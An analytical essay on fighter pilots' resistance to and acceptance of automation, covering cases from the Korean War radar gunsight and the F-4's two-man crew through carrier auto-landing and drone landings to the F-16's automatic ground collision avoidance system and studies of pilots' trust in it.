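Fighter pilots also earn respect by risking their lives, and some people conclude that a safer way of fighting deserves less honour. They argue that courage distinguishes a warrior, and that it means accepting danger to oneself for a worthwhile end. Someone who fights from a ground station, out of the enemy's reach, accepts no such danger. In their view, he may be skilful and useful, but he has not shown courage and should not receive a warrior's honours. The feeling is much older than drones, as Mindell found in his study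 of the *Monitor*, an ironclad warship of the American Civil War. Its crew felt well protected by their armour but thought the machinery diminished the glory of their fighting.

One reply is that danger is a harm people accept in order to fight, not the purpose of fighting. A commander who could destroy a target without risking anybody would be wrong to send a pilot into danger so that the pilot could be brave. Defenders of the warrior ethos can accept this and still hold that someone who did face danger deserves special honour. That view concerns how to honour people afterwards, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse a safer method beforehand.

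Others reply that remote crews need a different kind of courage, such as the courage to call off a strike their superiors want. That is a virtue, but office workers sometimes need it too, and it isn't what armies have traditionally meant by valour.

If honour depends on risk, many victories by crewed fighters also deserve less of it than they received. Fino points out that in most air-to-air engagements the attacker tried to creep up behind an enemy who hadn't seen him and shoot him in the back, rather than duel with him like a knight. A pilot who fires a long-range missile at an aircraft that cannot shoot back may also be in little danger from it.

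In 2013 the US military had to take a position on these arguments when it ranked a new medal. On 13 February Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for "extraordinary achievement" related to a military operation after 11 September 2001. It was intended for work such as flying combat drones and cyberwarfare, and could not be awarded for valour in combat. The Pentagon nevertheless ranked it above the Bronze Star, which troops can earn for heroism, and the Purple Heart, which goes to troops wounded or killed by the enemy. Veterans objected to the ranking, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal on 15 April, before anyone had received it.

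The medal's terms made no claim to valour, so a critic could accept that drone crews had achieved a great deal and still object to ranking achievement above wounds. Precedent only partly supported that objection, because troops can also earn the Bronze Star for meritorious service without any act of bravery. Two later forms of recognition avoid ranking remote achievement above wounds. In 2017 the armed forces introduced a bronze "R" that remote operators can wear on certain existing awards, and in 2019 the Air Force created a campaign medal for people who take part in combat from a distance.

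The dispute is good evidence that taking personal risks earns respect in the military, but it is poor evidence about automation, because a pilot can fly a drone by hand from the ground or use the autopilot in a fighter in the middle of a battle. The objections were also not specific to fighter pilots. The warrior ethos gives pilots even less reason to reject an aid such as Auto-GCAS, which prevents accidental crashes into the ground and doesn't reduce the danger they face from the enemy.

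### The argument about naval aviators

The *Proceedings* article treats uncrewed aircraft as the next threat to pilots' identity. It argues that naval aviation has built its identity around a person who sits in an aircraft and flies it, and that uncrewed aircraft turn that person into a remote operator or battlefield manager. People whose identity is threatened resist the technology and slow its adoption, which makes the whole force less effective.

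Its first precedent is the Navy's change from sail to steam. In 1869 a board controlled by line officers, whose expertise was in sailing, condemned the steamship *Wampanoag* and her class as "scarcely more than naval trash". The board predicted that she would be hard to handle and would roll in bad weather. But she had been steady and easy to handle during sea trials in bad weather, and had set a speed record of 16 knots. If the board knew the trial results, its doubts about her handling were a weak excuse for condemning her.

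The other precedent is DASH, a drone helicopter that destroyers used against submarines in the 1960s. Naval aviators did not want to be involved with it, so surface officers flew it as a side duty, often with little training and for only a few months at a time. Congress ended the programme after crewed helicopters had improved. That improvement would have been reason enough to cancel the drone, although the article attributes the cancellation to the aviators' identity. Still, a drone will probably perform worse if the most qualified operators avoid it, so their resistance may help create the poor record that later seems to justify that resistance.

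The article's remedy draws on William Bridges's model of organisational change, in which leaders must completely replace the old identity with one that includes the new technology. The article also advises leaders to stress how compatible uncrewed aircraft are with the old identity, which is hard to reconcile with replacing it. Fino's history supports the advice about compatibility, because the pilots he studied kept thinking of themselves as fighter pilots while their work changed almost beyond recognition.

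### A culture that also wants to win

Pilots who measure one another by aircraft shot down have a strong reason to adopt anything that helps them shoot down more. The third tenet of the myth therefore works against the second. A pilot may believe that victory should come from his own skill, but if a rival with better equipment keeps winning, the rival gets the praise.

The profession also has good habits for finding out what works. Fino says that fighter pilots spend countless hours planning, briefing and debriefing their flights. In the debrief after every flight, pilots reconstruct what happened and look for mistakes, including their own. This kind of feedback reduced disuse among the students.

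Fighter pilots accepted automation on a large scale in the F-15. Its computer did most of the work of the F-4's second crew member, and its radar could find targets far beyond the range of the best eyesight. During and after the 1977 exercises, its pilots changed their formations and learned to "sort" targets, deciding who would attack which aircraft before a dogfight could begin. Hankins concludes that the ideal of the flying knight survived because pilots expanded it to include technical skill. General Pete Quesada, the first head of the US civil aviation regulator, had anticipated the change in 1959, when he said of military pilots that "the day of the throttle jockey is past" (quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship*, 2020).

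Fino calls Vietnam-era pilots "exceedingly stubborn" about changing their tactics to suit new technology, and believes many pilots still misunderstand how their work is changing. But if professional identity can explain both the stubbornness and the eventual enthusiasm, it must also predict when each will occur to be a useful explanation.

### What identity predicts that doubt does not

If a pilot's only concern is reliability, he should treat two equally reliable aids alike when their failures are equally serious, whether they manage his fuel or aim his gun. If his professional identity also matters, he would probably resist the gun-aiming aid more, because pilots gain more status from gunnery than from managing fuel. He would resist most when a machine takes over the dogfight. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported that an AI-controlled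 F-16 had already flown against a human pilot.

A fair comparison is difficult because the tasks that give pilots standing are often also hard to automate and dangerous to get wrong, so pilots tend to doubt the automation for those reasons too. Resistance to an automatic dogfighter is evidence of identity's influence only if pilots more readily accept another aid with a similar record and similar consequences of failure.

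The explanations also differ on what should happen once an aid has proved reliable. Doubt should fade, while resistance that comes from identity should continue, like any other intent error. Habit also persists, but it doesn't explain why pilots would give up their old way of managing fuel and keep their old way of shooting.

If professional identity makes pilots resist automation, the most accomplished should resist most, since they have the most standing to lose. Well-founded self-confidence would produce the same pattern, so comparing pilots by experience is a weak test. A better test is whether pilots' use of an aid depends on who can see it. If using the aid looks like an admission of weakness, pilots should use it more when their colleagues can't see, and the stigma should disappear when everyone has to use it. Neither change makes the aid more reliable, so neither should make a difference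 if pilots avoid it because they doubt it.

Finally, if professional identity shapes how pilots respond to automation, they will probably care about how an aid affects their position as well as how much work it takes over. Byrnes argues that fighter culture can accept a robotic "loyal wingman" more readily than a remote cockpit that lets crews fly combat aircraft from anywhere. The wingman may be more automated, but it gives the pilot a subordinate, while the remote cockpit takes the pilot out of the aircraft.

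## Did earlier generations of military pilots reject aids that worked?

Before attributing pilots' refusal of an aid to professional identity, we need to know whether refusing it was a mistake, which depends on how well the aid worked. Four episodes in American military aviation look like resistance to better equipment: the radar gunsight in the Korean War, the two-man fighter crew in Vietnam, automatic landing on aircraft carriers, and drones that pilots landed by hand. For each, it matters how well the aid worked at the time, how pilots responded to it, what harm that did, and what ended the resistance.

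### The radar gunsight in Korea

The F-86 Sabre, the main American fighter against Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea, carried machine guns. A bullet takes time to arrive, so a pilot firing at an aircraft that crosses in front of him has to aim ahead of it. The distance he aims ahead, called the lead, is the target's crossing speed multiplied by the bullet's flight time. He needs to know the range to the target to work out the flight time.

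According to a 1948 Air Force lecture quoted in *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015), a pilot had to get within 800 yards of his target to score hits, even with a modern gunsight. If a bullet flies at a steady 2,700 feet per second, it covers 800 yards (2,400 feet) in about 0.9 seconds. A MiG crossing at 200 feet per second moves 178 feet in that time. A pilot who thinks the range is 1,800 feet will aim only 133 feet ahead and miss by about 44 feet, more than the MiG's wingspan. An error in range hardly matters if he is directly behind a MiG that is flying straight, because it has no crossing speed.

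Early Sabres carried the Mark 18 sight, which the propeller-driven Mustang had used in the Second World War. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Sabre Pilot*, the pilot set a switch to the enemy's wingspan (33 feet for a MiG-15), adjusted the range by hand and aimed through a dotted circle on a piece of glass. The sight then calculated how far ahead of the target to aim. Such sights use a gyroscope to measure how fast the fighter turns as it tracks the target, and multiply that rate by the bullet's flight time to get the lead angle. In one example, a turn of 4.8 degrees per second and a flight time of 0.9 seconds give a lead angle of about 4.2 degrees.

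With the A-1C(M) sight, the pilot no longer had to work out the range while he aimed. A small radar in the Sabre's nose measured the distance and fed it to the sight. Its successor, the A-4, worked on the same principle. According to the Royal Air Force's *Pilot's Notes* for the Sabre, the A-4's radar searched for a target, locked on to it and tracked it automatically, although the pilot could still enter the range by hand.

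If the radar locked on to the wrong thing, the pilot had to hold down a button for several seconds, a long time in a dogfight, until it dropped that target and searched farther out. At low altitude he had to reduce the radar's maximum range to keep it from locking on to the ground. He therefore no longer had to estimate the range to the target, but he still had to check what the radar was measuring.

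Hankins writes in *#BookReview* that many pilots resisted the new sight and lobbied for its removal, and calls the first generation of these sights "notoriously unreliable". Newer versions after mid-1952 were more dependable. AirVectors, an aviation history site, also describes the A-1C(M) as less reliable than the A-4 that replaced it on later Sabres.

Shortages of parts and maintenance in Korea made things worse. By January 1952, they had put 45% of the Sabres committed to the war out of action. Even the simpler A-4 sight needed highly trained technicians, so sights could easily fail at the front after working at the factory.

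Breakdowns explain only part of the resistance. According to the IDSA reviewer, an Indian Air Force fighter pilot, some pilots did not understand how the sights worked, and older men were reluctant to give up what they knew. In his account, the designers learned what combat required and the pilots came to accept the technology. If he is right, the pilots' complaints helped the designers produce a sight worth using.

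Laslie and Wetzel report that the pilots least willing to accept the sight, veterans of the Second World War, also had higher kill ratios, which gave their opinions weight. But their success does not show that they were right about the sight, because they also had more experience. The leaders in a Sabre formation also did most of the shooting while the wingmen watched for enemies behind them, so a young wingman could fly dozens of missions with an excellent sight and never fire at a MiG.

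One pilot's behaviour is more revealing. Harold Fischer, who shot down ten MiGs, flew Sabres for about six months until his capture in April 1953, so he was flying after the better sights had begun to arrive. He later recalled that before his first kill he switched the sight to manual ranging because he did not trust the automatic mode, then hit the MiG from about a mile behind. During another fight, the sight stopped working while he was firing, and he restored it by switching it off and on again.

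For his fifth kill, he turned off the radar and the computing sight while chasing a MiG from about 4,000 feet behind, raised the nose and fired. His tracers made a small halo around the MiG, which gradually caught fire. A later turning fight left him about 600 feet behind another MiG, and he used the radar sight. He said it worked "marvelously", and his first burst set the MiG on fire.

Fischer turned the automation off in long chases from behind, where the lead was small, and used it after a turning fight, where computing the lead by eye is hardest. Someone who judged the sight well would do roughly the same, but an outsider who only counted how often he switched it off might have taken him for a sceptic. However, he was describing his successes decades later, and nobody knows how many MiGs escaped because he had the automation off.

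In the best-known story of resistance, an ace, usually named as Francis Gabreski, stuck chewing gum on his windscreen and used it as a gunsight. The story may be true, but it should be treated as an anecdote unless a first-hand account supports it. Gum makes a fixed sight, which shows where the guns point but not how far ahead of a moving target to aim. An expert who could regularly get close behind his target would lose little by using one, but a novice might miss almost every turning target.

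Kill figures cannot show how much the sight helped. The final report of the Far East Air Forces, quoted in From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, attributed a ten-to-one victory ratio partly to superior armament and fire control. Taylor's *MIG Operations in Korea*, a paper for the Air War College, also lists an excellent gunsight among the American advantages. But From Balloons to Drones considers the ten-to-one ratio convincingly debunked. American tallies also differ, with one giving 792 MiGs for 78 Sabres (about 10 to 1) and another 818 for 58 (about 14 to 1).

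The monthly figures also rose before the sight improved. The two Sabre wings claimed 17 MiGs in February 1952 and 83 in March and April. The MiGs had started to fly lower, the supply of parts was recovering, and more trained jet pilots were arriving. Kills can also understate how well pilots aimed. In its first six months in Korea, the F-86A was credited with destroying 44 MiGs and with damaging or probably destroying another 77. The Air Force blamed this gap on weak machine guns, a problem that a better gunsight would not have fixed.

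Pilots who refused to rely on the early radar sight probably had good reason. Asking for its removal is harder to justify, because they could have kept it and set the range by hand, although removing it would have saved weight and maintenance. Some pilots' continued avoidance of the later versions was probably disuse, but the figures don't show how many.

### Two men in a Phantom

If pilots resent machines in particular, they should mind less when a person takes over part of their job. The F-4 Phantom allows a rough test. In the Air Force's F-4s, the man in the front seat commanded and flew the aircraft, while the man behind him worked the radar, helped identify enemy aircraft and got the radar locks that some missiles needed.

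The man in the back seat was not welcome, even though he too was a trained pilot. Fino says that crews called him the "GIB", for "guy in back", a somewhat derogatory name. This and the quarrels over credit for kills suggest that pilots could object to sharing a fight even when no machine had replaced them.

Many crewmen wanted a single-seat fighter, but this is weaker evidence that pilots rejected help than it appears. Back-seaters who wanted one had trained to fly but ended up operating the radar for another pilot. They weren't refusing help, because they were the ones providing it. Only the front-seat pilots' preferences bear on whether pilots accept assistance, and even those show attitudes rather than behavior. A pilot might complain about his back-seater but still act on everything he said in the air.

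Fino's account of a mission on 14 May 1967 shows why a second pair of eyes was useful in an F-4, whatever the state of the radar. Eight F-4s were escorting 19 fighter-bombers to a barracks near Hanoi when the leading fighter-bomber reported a MiG. Captain James Craig and his back-seater, Lieutenant James Talley, were the first F-4 crew to see the enemy. Craig then mistook two other aircraft for MiGs and was halfway through a turn when he realised they were American. The F-4s had modern radars and warnings from Air Force early warning controllers, but Craig still had to tell friend from foe by eye.

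IDSA's reviewer says that teamwork between the Phantom's two crewmen often determined the outcome of a fight, and that missiles accounted for over 85% of the aircraft's kills in Vietnam. A front-seat pilot who ignored his back-seater could therefore have put himself at a serious disadvantage. Finding out whether this happened often would require a record of the back-seater's calls, the pilot's responses and the enemy's position.

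The F-15 gave much of the back-seater's work to a computer, and its pilots adapted to it. Comparing the two aircraft suggests that pilots preferred automation to a colleague who might claim half the credit for a kill. But the F-15 also had a better radar, and its pilots did not have the option of flying with a back-seater instead. The comparison is evidence against a general dislike of automation, but it does not prove that pilots objected to back-seaters because of shared credit.

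Pilots also complained that early models of the F-4 had no gun, and here their doubts were well founded. Air Force leaders had expected guided missiles to replace the gun. In a 1977 interview that Fino quotes, Frederick Blesse, a Korean War ace, recalled arguing about guns in the early 1950s with William Momyer, a colonel who later directed the Air Force's operational requirements. Blesse said that a missile did not arm itself until it had flown about 1,500 feet, so a pilot in a close turning fight would need a gun. Momyer, who thought fighter pilots were attached to guns because they had scored kills with them, replied that there would be no close fights and that "all the missiles work".

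Earlier generations of military pilots did not reject aids that worked. The Air Force took an early version of its Falcon missile out of service for six months in 1957. Inspectors had found that 37.5% of the Falcons in storage failed to meet operational standards, and another 16.5% failed a later check. Fino concludes that Momyer's faith in missiles proved baseless in Vietnam. In 1967 the wing at Da Nang, where Blesse was by then a senior officer, began flying F-4s with a gun mounted underneath.

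Blesse was recalling an argument in which events had proved him right, so he may have remembered his own words as better than they were. But the evidence that the missiles failed doesn't depend on his memory. Momyer attributed the pilots' objection to their attachment to an old weapon and seems to have given too little thought to whether they were right. Anyone who attributes resistance to pilot culture can make the same mistake. The misuse here was by the leaders, who relied on missiles where a mixture of weapons would have worked better.

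### Landing on an aircraft carrier

The US Navy made its first fully automatic carrier landing in August 1957, aboard USS *Antietam*. In the system it developed from trials that included this landing, a radar on the ship tracks the approaching aircraft. A computer compares the aircraft's position with the correct path, allows for the deck's movement, and radios corrections to the autopilot. In Mode I, the autopilot flies all the way to the deck. In Mode II, the pilot flies the approach using a display that shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

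Naval aviators have generally described hand-flown landings as routine and Mode I as an occasional choice. These are impressions, not a measured rate of disuse. That rate would have to be calculated only from approaches where the equipment was working on both the ship and the aircraft and the pilot was free to use it.

Pilots had a practical reason to land by hand. The ship's radar can fail, and a captain hiding from an enemy may switch it off, so every pilot needs to be able to land without it. He keeps that skill only by practising. Suppose the automatic system misses 2% of landings, a practised pilot 5%, and a pilot out of practice 20%. If the system is available for 90 of every 100 landings, a pilot who uses it whenever he can will miss 3.8 landings on average, 2 of them among the 10 he has to fly by hand.

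If he also flies half of the other 90 by hand, and this keeps him in practice, he will miss about 3.7 in total. He does slightly better overall, even though the autopilot would have been safer for each practice landing. If the system is available 99% of the time, the pilot who always uses it does better, with 2.2 misses against 3.5 for the one who practises. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for hand landing depends on how often the automation is unavailable and how quickly the skill fades.

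Pride may have mattered too. An experienced pilot called a landing signal officer stands beside the landing area and grades each approach, and squadrons commonly post the grades for everyone to see. A pilot who lets the autopilot land gives up a chance to show his skill. Pride and the need for practice both lead pilots to land by hand more often, so we cannot tell the two motives apart by counting hand landings.

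Pilots welcomed later landing software, which gave them a different kind of help. The Navy tested the software, now called Precision Landing Mode, at sea in 2015 under the name MAGIC CARPET and began sending an early version to squadrons the following year. In an ordinary approach, the pilot adjusts his descent mainly with engine power, and each change disturbs the aircraft in other ways that he has to correct. With the software, he uses the stick to move the aircraft's path up or down, and the computer coordinates the engines and control surfaces.

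Their welcome fits the identity explanation in that the pilot still lands the aircraft. But software that makes landing easier for everyone should narrow the gap between the best pilots and the rest, much as the gunsight did, so under that explanation it should worry the best pilots. The software also has practical advantages over Mode I. It runs on the aircraft's own computers, so a pilot can use it when the ship's landing radar is off, and he can change the flight path at any moment without disengaging it. Pilots who cared only about reliability would also have liked it.

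### Landing drones by hand

For years, Air Force pilots landed Predator and Reaper drones by hand. They did so from a ground station near the runway because satellite delay made it difficult to land the drones from the United States. The pilot watched the runway through a camera in the nose, had little peripheral vision and could not feel the aircraft move. The Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, landed itself under the supervision of soldiers who did not have to be pilots.

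Predators crashed on landing often enough for critics to ask why the Air Force did not copy the Army. But overall accident rates, which the services usually give per 100,000 flight hours, are a poor guide to the answer. They include engine failures and lost radio links, which automatic landing would not necessarily prevent, and they depend on how long the flights are. If two fleets each crash on one landing in 2,000, but one flies for 20 hours at a time and the other for 5, they will have 2.5 and 10 landing crashes per 100,000 hours. A fair comparison would use landing accidents per landing, for similar aircraft at similar airfields.

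The Air Force also had engineering reasons for the difference. The Predator began in the 1990s as a demonstration project and was soon used in combat, with a ground station built around a pilot's stick and throttle. Adding automatic landing meant new software, new equipment and a test programme at a time when commanders wanted every available drone in the air. The Army ordered the Gray Eagle later and could include automatic landing from the start. It also planned to use operators who were not pilots, so automation saved it a great deal of training. The Air Force was already assigning trained pilots to its drones, so automation would have saved it less training.

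Culture may have influenced the decision to use pilots in the first place. Whether it did is part of a wider dispute about the Air Force and drones. Fino told Laslie and Wetzel that some people call drone pilots unskilled because they do not fly in the traditional sense. He considers them "just differently skilled" and thinks a modern fighter pilot's work is more like theirs than like an F-86 pilot's. Landing by hand was the part of a drone pilot's job that looked most like ordinary flying, so drone pilots may have valued it as proof that they were still pilots. A good test of this guess would be whether they kept landing by hand once they had a dependable alternative.

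Before the Air Force added automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper, its pilots had no automatic system to switch on, so landing by hand was not disuse. If there was a mistake, it was made by the people who decided what to buy. Judging their decision would mean weighing the cost of fitting the system earlier against the aircraft it would have saved.

### Verdicts

None of the cases offers good enough evidence for a verdict of clear disuse.

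| Case | How well the aid worked at the time | Cost of not using it | What ended the resistance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar gunsight before mid-1952 | Unreliable and hard to maintain | Unknown | More reliable versions | Justified rejection of automatic ranging |
| Radar gunsight after mid-1952 | Better, with some failures | Unknown, probably highest in turning fights | Younger pilots learned to use it | Undetermined, with some disuse likely |
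| Second crewman in the F-4 | Useful as radar operator and lookout | Unknown | The F-15 gave much of his work to a computer | Undetermined |
| Missiles without a gun on the F-4 | Often failed, and useless at very short range | None, since pilots wanted a gun as well as missiles | The Air Force added a gun | Justified objection |
| Fully automatic carrier landing | Capable, but dependent on the ship's equipment | Unknown, and partly offset by practice | Pilots accepted software that left them in control | Undetermined |
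| Automatic landing for Air Force drones | In use on the Army's Gray Eagle | Some avoidable crashes, number unknown | The Air Force added it to the Reaper | No disuse by pilots; undetermined for the Air Force |

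## Why did fighter pilots resist automatic ground collision avoidance, and what changed their minds?

In most of the older cases, we can't tell whether pilots were right to reject the aid, because nobody recorded what it would have done. Auto-GCAS is much better documented. Researchers interviewed its test pilots before the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and questioned squadron pilots for three years afterwards. The Air Force also counts the pilots the system has saved. Pilots had an obvious reason to dislike Auto-GCAS, since it takes control of the aircraft without waiting for their agreement.

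### Why warnings were not enough

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. A fighter pilot may crash this way if a hard turn drains blood from his brain and he passes out, leaving the aircraft diving. In cloud or at night, he may suffer spatial disorientation and feel level while he is banked and descending. He may also watch a target so intently that he forgets his height.

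Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* reports the Air Force's estimate that controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) caused 26% of F-16 losses but 75% of deaths. Ejection probably explains the difference, because a pilot whose engine fails usually has time to eject, while a pilot about to fly into the ground often doesn't know he is in danger. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto-GCAS, also attributes 75% of deaths to CFIT but puts its share of F-16 losses at roughly half.

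Before Auto-GCAS, the main defence against hitting the ground was a warning. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, gives three reasons why warnings didn't solve the problem. Warnings often sound when there is no danger, so pilots turn them off. They can't help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. A pilot who does hear one may misunderstand it or pull up in the wrong way. A 2005–06 study for the Pentagon's safety council found that the CFIT rate had not changed, although the services had added many ground warning systems.

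Captain George Houghton died in June 2009 while practising steep gun attacks on ground targets at night in an F-16, an aircraft fairly new to him. According to FlightGlobal, Air Force investigators concluded that he had concentrated too hard on the laser spot marking his target. He did not respond to three cockpit alert systems or to a ground controller's urgent calls to pull up, so a fourth alert would probably not have helped.

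Auto-GCAS doesn't need the pilot to respond. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path, and compares that path with the height of the nearby ground. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

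### The nuisance budget

If an automatic pull-up starts too soon, it spoils the attack of a pilot who is diving at the ground on purpose. A warning or automatic manoeuvre that comes before the pilot thinks it necessary is called a nuisance activation. In 1997 the development team ran flight tests to find out how late a recovery had to start for pilots to accept it.

The test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment. The ratings helped the team spot when a pilot had misjudged the approach and pulled up earlier or later than he meant to.

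Earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. This team defined it by the time left before even the aircraft's hardest recovery would fail to clear the terrain. They found that pilots would accept a recovery that used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They called this interval the nuisance budget.

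Time works better than height because aircraft approach the ground at very different speeds. A fighter descending at 500 feet per second covers 750 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 50 feet per second covers 75. If the software used a 750-foot margin for every pilot, it would take control from the slower one 15 seconds before it had to, and he would reasonably find that a nuisance.

The budget also limited how wrong the software could be. The map may understate the height of a hill, the navigation system may misplace the aircraft, and the aircraft may pull up less sharply than the computer predicts. The software has to start the recovery early enough to allow for all these errors, but the combined allowance cannot exceed 1.5 seconds. Much of the engineering therefore went into reducing uncertainty.

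Niedober and colleagues use the same figure to argue that no warning can be free of nuisance. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come half a second before he thinks it necessary. They conclude that designers had to remove the pilot's reaction time from the process. The argument has a small weakness, because the tests measured when pilots pulled up, and a pilot might tolerate a noise half a second early more easily than an early pull-up. But it explains why better warnings would not have been enough, even for pilots who were awake and paying attention.

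Auto-GCAS's designers followed three rules in order of priority, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine. First, the system must do no harm, so it may not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, dogfighting or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

Putting crash prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off for half of their flights, while another prevents 90% and they leave it on. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, the first version prevents about 50% of them and the second prevents 90%.

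### Thirty years of delay

Work on automatic ground collision avoidance began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version used a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground and protected the aircraft in only some of the conditions in which an F-16 flies. Engineers added a digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992, but until 1997 the Air Force treated the system as support for other tests, never as a main subject of research. Development money ran out in 1996, and the team looked for foreign partners. Sweden joined, and in 1998 the team tested a version that covered the F-16's full range of flight.

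Pilots who objected to the system before 1998 were therefore objecting to something unfinished. Mark Wilkins, a retired colonel who worked on aviation safety for the Pentagon, told FlightGlobal in 2009 that even the 1998 version had a few bugs. The evidence was much stronger by the end of testing in 2010. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If future recoveries resembled those in the tests, a failure rate above about 1 in 560 would be unlikely. However, test crews choose their conditions, and a successful recovery in a planned dive is weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt an ordinary mission.

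Bad statistics also held the programme back. In Shapiro's account, the system worked fully by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it because of data on disoriented pilots flying into the ground. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme from 2003 and found that the earlier analysis had counted accidents without the hours flown, so it could not compare accident rates. With the flying hours included, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 in aircraft.

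Full coverage came only in 1998, according to Niedober and colleagues' history, which doesn't support the claim that a finished system was going unused in the early 1990s. Bad statistics could still have delayed the system after 1998. The turning point came in May 2003, when the Secretary of Defense sent a memo telling the services to halve their accidents. The safety council's study then found that fighters could meet this target only with Auto-GCAS. In 2006–07 the council provided $2.5 million, less than a tenth of the value of one F-16 the Air Force lost in 2014, to start the programme that finished the research.

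Such a small sum suggests that priority mattered at least as much as cost. Test pilots said in interviews that combat systems were often funded before safety systems, and that many people thought of Auto-GCAS as only a safety system. Its supporters responded by presenting it as an improvement in combat capability too. This was reasonable, because the Air Force can no longer use an F-16 in combat if it has crashed into a hillside.

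Accounts differ on whether fighter pilots resisted Auto-GCAS. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), military researchers, say in their presentation *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", and they describe its late arrival as an example of distrust causing deaths. FlightGlobal also reported resistance from pilots concerned about handing control to the computer. Mark Skoog, who managed the work at NASA, said fighter pilots had once resisted it, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. But a pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, who had himself been disoriented in an F-16, said the fighter communities had long been asking for such a system.

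Pilots did resist the system, but these accounts don't identify any decision that their resistance blocked. Niedober and colleagues attribute the pace of the work to who paid for it and who wanted it. Skoog said it was hard to get the message to the people who controlled the funds. Some of those people were pilots, though, and test pilots thought that older colleagues, including some in administrative jobs, might be the slowest to trust the system. A general who believes that good pilots don't fly into the ground can delay the system by ranking it below a new missile, and in the budget that resistance will look like a question of priorities.

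The losses caused by the delay are also hard to estimate. The Air Force's figures give the share of losses due to CFIT, but not a total for 1984 to 2014. AFRL counted 10 aircraft saved between September 2014 and July 2020, or about 1.7 a year. If earlier pilots got into trouble at a similar rate, roughly one or two F-16s, and usually their pilots, were lost for each year of delay. The number could easily be higher for years when the Air Force flew more F-16s.

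### What the test pilots thought

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots before Auto-GCAS entered service. The 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, had all flown the system at least once and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. They completed an online questionnaire and an interview. The researchers also watched test missions, from briefing to debriefing, and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and social events.

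The researchers found that some people in the Air Force believed that "CFIT weeds out the weak", which implies that good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. This is close to identity threat, since a pilot who thinks that only weak pilots need Auto-GCAS may feel that wanting it lowers his standing. But the researchers didn't report how many people held the belief, and they attributed it to individuals in the Air Force rather than to the test pilots in the study.

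The test pilots showed a milder version of the same attitude. Several said Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but didn't mention benefits to themselves, and nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in a CFIT accident. One interviewee explained that a pilot doesn't set out expecting to hit the ground. Koltai and colleagues warn that this attitude could lead to disuse.

A pilot doesn't have to be very vain to think this way. Suppose each pilot has a 2% chance of a CFIT crash during his career. In a group of 40 pilots, there is about a 55% chance that at least one will crash this way. Most pilots would then be right to expect never to need Auto-GCAS, though many would know somebody who did. A pilot misjudges the risk only if he concludes that his own is zero or that avoiding a 2% chance of dying isn't worth a little inconvenience.

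Eleven of the 15 pilots also placed themselves on Lee and See's diagram of trust and capability, once for when they first encountered the system and once for the present. They tended to start in the region of under-trust and move towards the diagonal, where trust matches capability, as they gained experience. They finished slightly below it, and described their remaining doubt as healthy scepticism that was part of their training. Their early doubts were reasonable, because a test pilot should not trust a prototype straight away.

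The diagram is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. The pilots were recalling their initial trust, sometimes years later, and the horizontal axis showed the system's capability as they perceived it. A point near the diagonal therefore means that a pilot's trust roughly matches his own estimate of what Auto-GCAS can do, and that estimate may be wrong.

The researchers then asked how much automation the pilots would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS, using a ten-level scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human. For 64% of pilots, the highest acceptable level was 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did. That percentage fits 7 pilots out of 11 or 9 out of 14,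 but no whole number out of 15, so at least one pilot probably didn't answer.

This result is surprising given pilots' supposed reluctance to give up control, but less so because these pilots had helped develop the system. Those with the least exposure to it chose the lowest levels, perhaps because experience wins people over or because doubters spend less time on such projects. Niedober and colleagues put the same question to 15 of the system's engineers, and 80% chose level 7. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46%, so they seem to have understood the pilots fairly well.

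Three of the 15 test pilots expected Auto-GCAS to change how pilots fly, and one said that he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because he had the system. Koltai and colleagues call this misuse, because the designers meant pilots to fly as they always had. Whether the pilot is relying on the system too much depends on why he is flying low. If flying lower hides him from enemy radar, the trade may be sensible, but if he is flying low over the desert for fun, he is reducing his safety margin for no tactical benefit.

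The same worry led to an argument over the display. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. Supporters said the chevrons made the system predictable and let the pilot recover on his own first. Opponents feared pilots would use them to judge how close they could fly to the ground. Developmental test pilots, who work on new systems, typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots, who check whether a system suits squadron use, wanted them on.

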